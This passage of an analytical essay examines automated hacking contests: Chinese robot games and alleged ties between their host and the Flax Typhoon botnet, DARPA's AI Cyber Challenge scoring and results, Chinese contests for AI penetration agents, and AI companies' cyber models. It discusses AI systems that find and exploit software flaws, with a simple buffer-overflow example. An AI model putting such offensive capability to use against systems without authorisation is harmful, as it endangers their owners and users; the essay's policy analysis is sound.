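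A court can order a website seized without finding anyone guilty, and the governments that imposed sanctions share intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But private researchers saw much of this activity before the FBI acted. Black Lotus Labs, a threat-research team at the telecoms company Lumen, identified the botnet in July 2023, and Microsoft had separately described Flax Typhoon. The most concrete link to Integrity is that the botnet's control application prominently displayed "KRLab", one of the company's main public brands.

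If the accusations are right, the company that ran the robot games was also working for state hackers. This is much closer to what Cary warned about than anything he could cite in 2021. Cary and Benincasa say a range operator can store records of how contestants break in and how defenders respond. They think such records probably helped Integrity's operations, but can't say how much. In a robot game, the host could record every exploit the robots sent to the target machines. It could get the robots themselves only if it had access to the computers they ran on.

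The tools that investigators have described do a different job from the robots. Microscan, one of the two that the FBI targeted in 2026, has been in use since 2017, the year of the first game, and runs scripts that check websites for specific vulnerabilities. FishHub helps with phishing, which means tricking people into letting malware in. Another tool, EBurst, guesses email passwords. In the example of the program with the 16-byte slot, a robot is supposed to discover that the length check is missing. Once somebody had written a script for that flaw, a scanner like Microscan could look for servers running the faulty version. The Treasury Department says that Flax Typhoon gets into networks through publicly known vulnerabilities, so it can break in without a machine that finds new ones.

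### From an iPhone exploit to a robot

Cary cites an iPhone exploit as evidence that state hackers would adopt the robots. *MIT Technology Review* traced the exploit to the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. A Qihoo 360 researcher won $200,000 for it at the Tianfu Cup in November 2018, and the Chinese government used it before Apple released a patch in January 2019. The government may have obtained it because of the notice, issued five months before the contest, that required contestants to report vulnerabilities.

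The case shows that Chinese state hackers watch contests and can act fast, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do with a robot. The iPhone exploit was finished and worked on a device the targets already carried, so anyone who received the code and an explanation could use it, at least until Apple's patch arrived. A robot from the games had only been shown to break some small programs chosen by the organisers. To get an iPhone exploit out of it, a hacking team would have to adapt it to far larger and better-defended software and keep people on hand who understood it. Cary accepts part of this, writing that the systems need specialists to run them and that nobody had yet built one that handled the full vulnerability lifecycle.

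Two good replies support Cary's view. A robot that did work on real software would be worth much more than any single exploit, because it could find another flaw after each patch. The military also had at least one competitive robot from the start and didn't need to acquire one, because Halfbit, the winner of the first game, was a PLA team. It is unknown whether anyone there developed that robot into something useful.

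The state might also gain people from the contests, and the evidence for this is more suggestive. Cary and Benincasa describe the Zhujian Cup, a student contest held at the end of 2023 by Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does defence research. Students had to complete a political background check and promise to delete any data they took and any backdoors they left on the target. Neither promise makes much sense on a simulated network, and no one is known to have provided one for the cup. Cary and Benincasa suspect that the students attacked a real intelligence target, but acknowledge that they have no conclusive proof. The cup was a contest for people, and nothing in their account suggests that robots took part.

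None of these public accounts contains evidence linking a tool from the robot games to a state hacking operation. Cary and Benincasa, who had far more contests to draw on than Cary had in 2021, don't report such a link, and the announcements about Integrity's botnet and the press reports on its seized tools don't mention the robots. This is only weak reassurance, because investigators usually see only the exploit that an attacker used. An exploit can look exactly the same whether a robot or a person found the flaw, so a robot working inside a Chinese laboratory might leave no trace on a victim's network.

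## Whether public contests work: the AI Cyber Challenge and China's contests for AI agents

Cary recommended public contests with large prizes, noting that the 2016 contest had helped to launch a few companies. Bruce Schneier made a similar case at the time in an essay reposted on Schneier on Security as *AIs as Computer Hackers*. He found it inexplicable that DARPA had never repeated the event, since a contest makes teams put all the components together and test them against other people's.

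DARPA's choice has a simpler explanation. A grand challenge tests once whether an idea works, and Cary himself points out that the model doesn't suit annual contests. Three programmes then carried on parts of the research: CHESS, Assured Micropatching, and Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS). CHESS, which paired machines with human experts, was meant to build on the 2016 contest, according to Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Merge Human and Computer Cyber Defenders* (2018). DARPA's *Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security* explains that the agency wanted to record how hackers reason about software and to build systems that could work with people who had never hacked anything. A contest is poorly suited to this research because its results seldom show why a competitor scored.

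By 2024 Cary was also warier of China's example. Cary and Benincasa hoped it would inspire policymakers elsewhere but advised against "outright imitation", because they thought holding so many national contests in one country was wasteful. Their warning is mostly about dozens of overlapping contests for people, so it is a weak argument against a single large contest for machines, which the United States held next.

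### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) in 2023 and ran it with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Perri Adams created it, according to DARPA's *Perri Adams*. Adams is also the first person Cary thanks in the 2021 report, which suggests only that Adams helped Cary in some way. There is no evidence that the report led to the challenge, although the dates allow it, since Adams was a technical adviser at DARPA before becoming a programme manager there in 2022, according to RSA Conference's *Perri Adams*. Ideas could just as easily have passed from Adams to Cary, but there is no evidence of that either.

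The prizes were on the scale Cary had in mind. Forty-two teams entered, and the seven that advanced from a semifinal in August 2024 received $2 million each to improve their systems, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. The top three in the August 2025 final won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA (2024) put the total at $29.5 million, nearly eight times what the top three shared in 2016. Any team that accepted prize money had to release its system as open source.

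Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the contest in *SoK*. Many of them were on the winning team and several worked for the organisers, so they had excellent access to the data but also an interest in how the contest looks.

The final ran for about six days and used 24 real open-source projects instead of small programs on a purpose-built operating system. The projects included curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers planted flaws in most of the projects and gave teams the source code. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models, and nobody could intervene once play began. The winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), adds that the systems had no internet access beyond the approved models and the files they needed for setup.

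A team could submit four things:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof: an input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking submissions about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

For the first three, immediate submissions earned the higher figure and last-minute ones earned the lower. In the example of the 16-byte slot, "SAVE" followed by 200 letters would be a proof, worth 2 points if the team sent it at once. Adding the missing length check would be a patch, worth 6 if sent at once. Teams earned more for linking the two correctly but were penalized for a wrong link.

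Wrong submissions also lowered a team's score for the whole challenge, but not by much. A team lost 6% if half its submissions were wrong and 13% if 60% were. Both figures match the error rate raised to the fourth power (0.5⁴ is 0.0625 and 0.6⁴ is about 0.13), so the penalty is tiny for occasional mistakes but rises steeply for teams that spam submissions.

In the 2016 contest, a patch helped a team only if it stopped a rival's exploit. The AI Cyber Challenge rewarded the patch itself, which the organisers tested against the proofs from every team. They also rewarded speed and the sorting of good warnings from bad, which the earlier contest had not scored. But they dropped the attack component, so a proof only had to make the program crash or misbehave, much like a submission to AutoPwn, and did not have to take control of it. The contest covered two of the three jobs in Cary's vulnerability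 lifecycle, and its results are weak evidence of how well the systems could have written exploits.

### What happened in the final

The teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first said 70 flaws were planted and later corrected the number. In the corrected announcement, DARPA still wrongly states that the teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified. They patched 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of those they found.

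At the semifinal, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Results improved a lot in a year, but the budgets, rules and language models had also changed, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the teams' own work.

The totals also pool all seven teams, whose scores varied enormously:

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
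| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

42-b3yond-6ug earned more points from proofs than any team except the winner, but it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code and came sixth. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so the inaccuracy cost it $1.5 million. Both of those teams also stalled partway through, probably because Wireshark's compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Following 0xaww's advice about error handling would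 have earned teams in this contest a lot more prize money.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably ran only standard methods would have placed in the top three. They tested those methods separately under laboratory conditions. A plain fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33 flaws when the researchers gave it the inputs that triggered them.

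Language models helped most where fuzzers get stuck. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the plain fuzzer had missed. In the 16-byte example, a fuzzer has to hit on "SAVE" by chance and symbolic execution has to solve for it, but a language model can read the source code and write a message that starts with that word. The contest's obstacles were harder versions of this one, such as compressed data or forms embedded in PDF files. The models still failed on some flaws that lay behind several steps of encryption.

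The patches are less trustworthy than the proofs, because a patch can pass every automated check and still be wrong. For instance, rejecting messages of exactly 200 letters would stop the crash in the example but leave the flaw in place. Zhang and colleagues had experts read the patches from Claude Code and a simpler agent. Of the patches that had passed the automated checks, 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the simpler agent's were wrong. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits did better in the final but still got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that the team behind OSS-CRS, a project that grew out of the contest, later reviewed 630 AI-written patches and judged 20% to 40% incorrect.

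DARPA's figure of about $152 per task probably leaves out cloud computing, unless it counts duplicate submissions. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as a successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle, and puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. At $152 per task, the total would imply about 2,360 successes. Seven perfect teams could have managed only about 1,400 on the planted flaws and the 13 warnings, and the real flaws they found wouldn't make up the difference. The $82,000 alone would imply about 540 successes, which is more believable. Total spending comes to about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched, not counting the millions spent building the systems.

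The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 just after the final, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives 27 and reports that engineers reproduced all of them, but some didn't qualify as security problems. For example, one project warns users to expect any kind of error when its software processes documents, so an input that merely caused an error was not a vulnerability by its standards.

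### What became of the systems

Publishing the code didn't make it easy to use. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven systems more than half a year after the final and found them "largely unusable" outside their original teams. The systems depended on a cloud environment that no longer existed, and Team Atlanta's needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. "Largely unusable" may be a little strong, since Chin and colleagues had a remedy to promote and four teams had already published a standalone version or a guide to running their system locally.

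Their remedy, OSS-CRS, lets people run and combine such systems on their own computers. They found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects using a version of Team Atlanta's system adapted to OSS-CRS. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, took over hosting OSS-CRS in April 2026.

DARPA also offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Companies that run power, water and other critical infrastructure have been slower to take an interest. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, and its researcher Tyler Nighswander blamed red tape and a general reluctance to adopt new technology.

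Cary's hope that prizes would turn winners into businesses has only partly come true. The contest brought new work to Theori and Trail of Bits, but both were already established companies. Theori, in business since 2016, now sells its system under the name Xint. DARPA has chosen Xint to look for flaws in messaging apps used across the American military, according to the company's announcement, *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026). Trail of Bits decided against selling its system because doing so would have changed the firm too much.

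### China's contests for AI agents

Chinese contests now also involve language models. In 2025 the technology company Tencent held an "Intelligent Penetration Challenge", in which teams built AI agents to carry out hacking tasks without human help. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system as an attacker would, which involves more than finding a flaw in a program the organisers supply. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* describes 238 teams competing over seven days and 14 stages. The university's team came second, and the announcement praises its "breakthroughs" but doesn't give the number of targets the agents broke into. Cary found the same problem with university announcements in 2021.

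The Hong Kong government's Digital Policy Office held the first "AI x Cybersecurity Challenge" in summer 2026, together with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, an industry association and the Hong Kong arm of China Mobile. It drew 290 teams from Hong Kong, mainland China and abroad, according to Zeng (2026), *Final round of inaugural "AI x Cybersecurity Challenge" held*. Forty reached the four-hour final, where they used AI and automated tools to find vulnerabilities in a simulated environment. Zeng presents the event as a defensive exercise but mentions only finding vulnerabilities. It's also unclear whether people could help their tools during the final, which Tencent's contest did not allow.

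Both contests were far larger than the first robot game, which had 22 teams, probably in part because entering has become easier. AutoDES depended on a set of specialised tools, while a small team can now build an agent around an existing language model. Tencent's contest had 518 participants, about two per team.

Neither account mentions a military organiser, which doesn't fit the trend Cary described. Two contests are too few to show that the army has lost interest, and it may need public events less now that so many civilians build these agents. The accounts also mention no equivalent of DARPA's rule that finalists publish their systems, so outsiders can learn much less from the Chinese contests than from the American one.

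### Contests and the companies that make the models

By 2026, much of the news about automated hacking came from AI companies. In January, the maintainers of OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet, announced twelve new vulnerabilities. In a post quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, the security company AISLE says its AI system found all twelve. Anthropic then announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous to release publicly. Nighswander was unimpressed and told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now."

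OpenAI gave Trail of Bits GPT-5.5-Cyber to use on open-source software. In one week the company's engineers found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). In November OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching vulnerabilities, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*. Johnson (2026) also reports, in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, that cheaper models have become much better at hacking. In December two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest cyber range that the British government's AI Security Institute had built, according to Kovacs (2026) in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

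It seems clear that the model developers now lead the field. They also had a large part in the AI Cyber Challenge, where about 94% of the finalists' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. This weakens one argument for the contest's open-source tools, that they are much cheaper than the big companies' products. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warned that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on Claude and learn very little. He may be right that a well-designed system wastes less, but the finalists' systems still relied mainly on paid commercial models. Zhang and colleagues found that only one team used an open-source model it had trained further.

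Contests still have an advantage as tests. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge had planted 63 flaws, so they could tell that the teams had missed nine. Nobody knows how many flaws AISLE's system missed in OpenSSL, or how many Trail of Bits' engineers missed in their 19 projects. But a test doesn't need prizes or rival teams, as the British cyber range shows, and a government can run one whenever a new model comes out. DARPA's contest took two years, and language models changed a great deal in that time.

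The case that contests supply skilled people is stronger. Trail of Bits had experienced engineers to assign to the OpenAI project, and they spent the week working directly with the software's maintainers. Cary and Benincasa point out that hackers learn shorter routes into a system by watching better hackers, and the American contest made some of this learning possible for machines by publishing the code. This doesn't prove that the contest produced the talent, since most finalists were already accomplished researchers.

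DARPA's scoring also remains relevant, because it rewarded teams both for proving that a flaw was real and for writing a patch that worked. Overwhelmed maintainers need both, now that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty. OpenSSF (2026) describes AI tools uncovering hundreds of thousands of existing vulnerabilities, faster than people can deal with them. Chin and colleagues recount that the curl project had already closed its reward scheme for reported bugs because reviewers couldn't keep up with unconfirmed AI-written submissions.

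Maintainers would probably want a harsher penalty for mistakes. A team could be wrong half the time and lose only 6% of its points, while a volunteer would have to read every submission. The later bonus scheme came closer to what maintainers need, because DARPA also tracked how the teams dealt with them.
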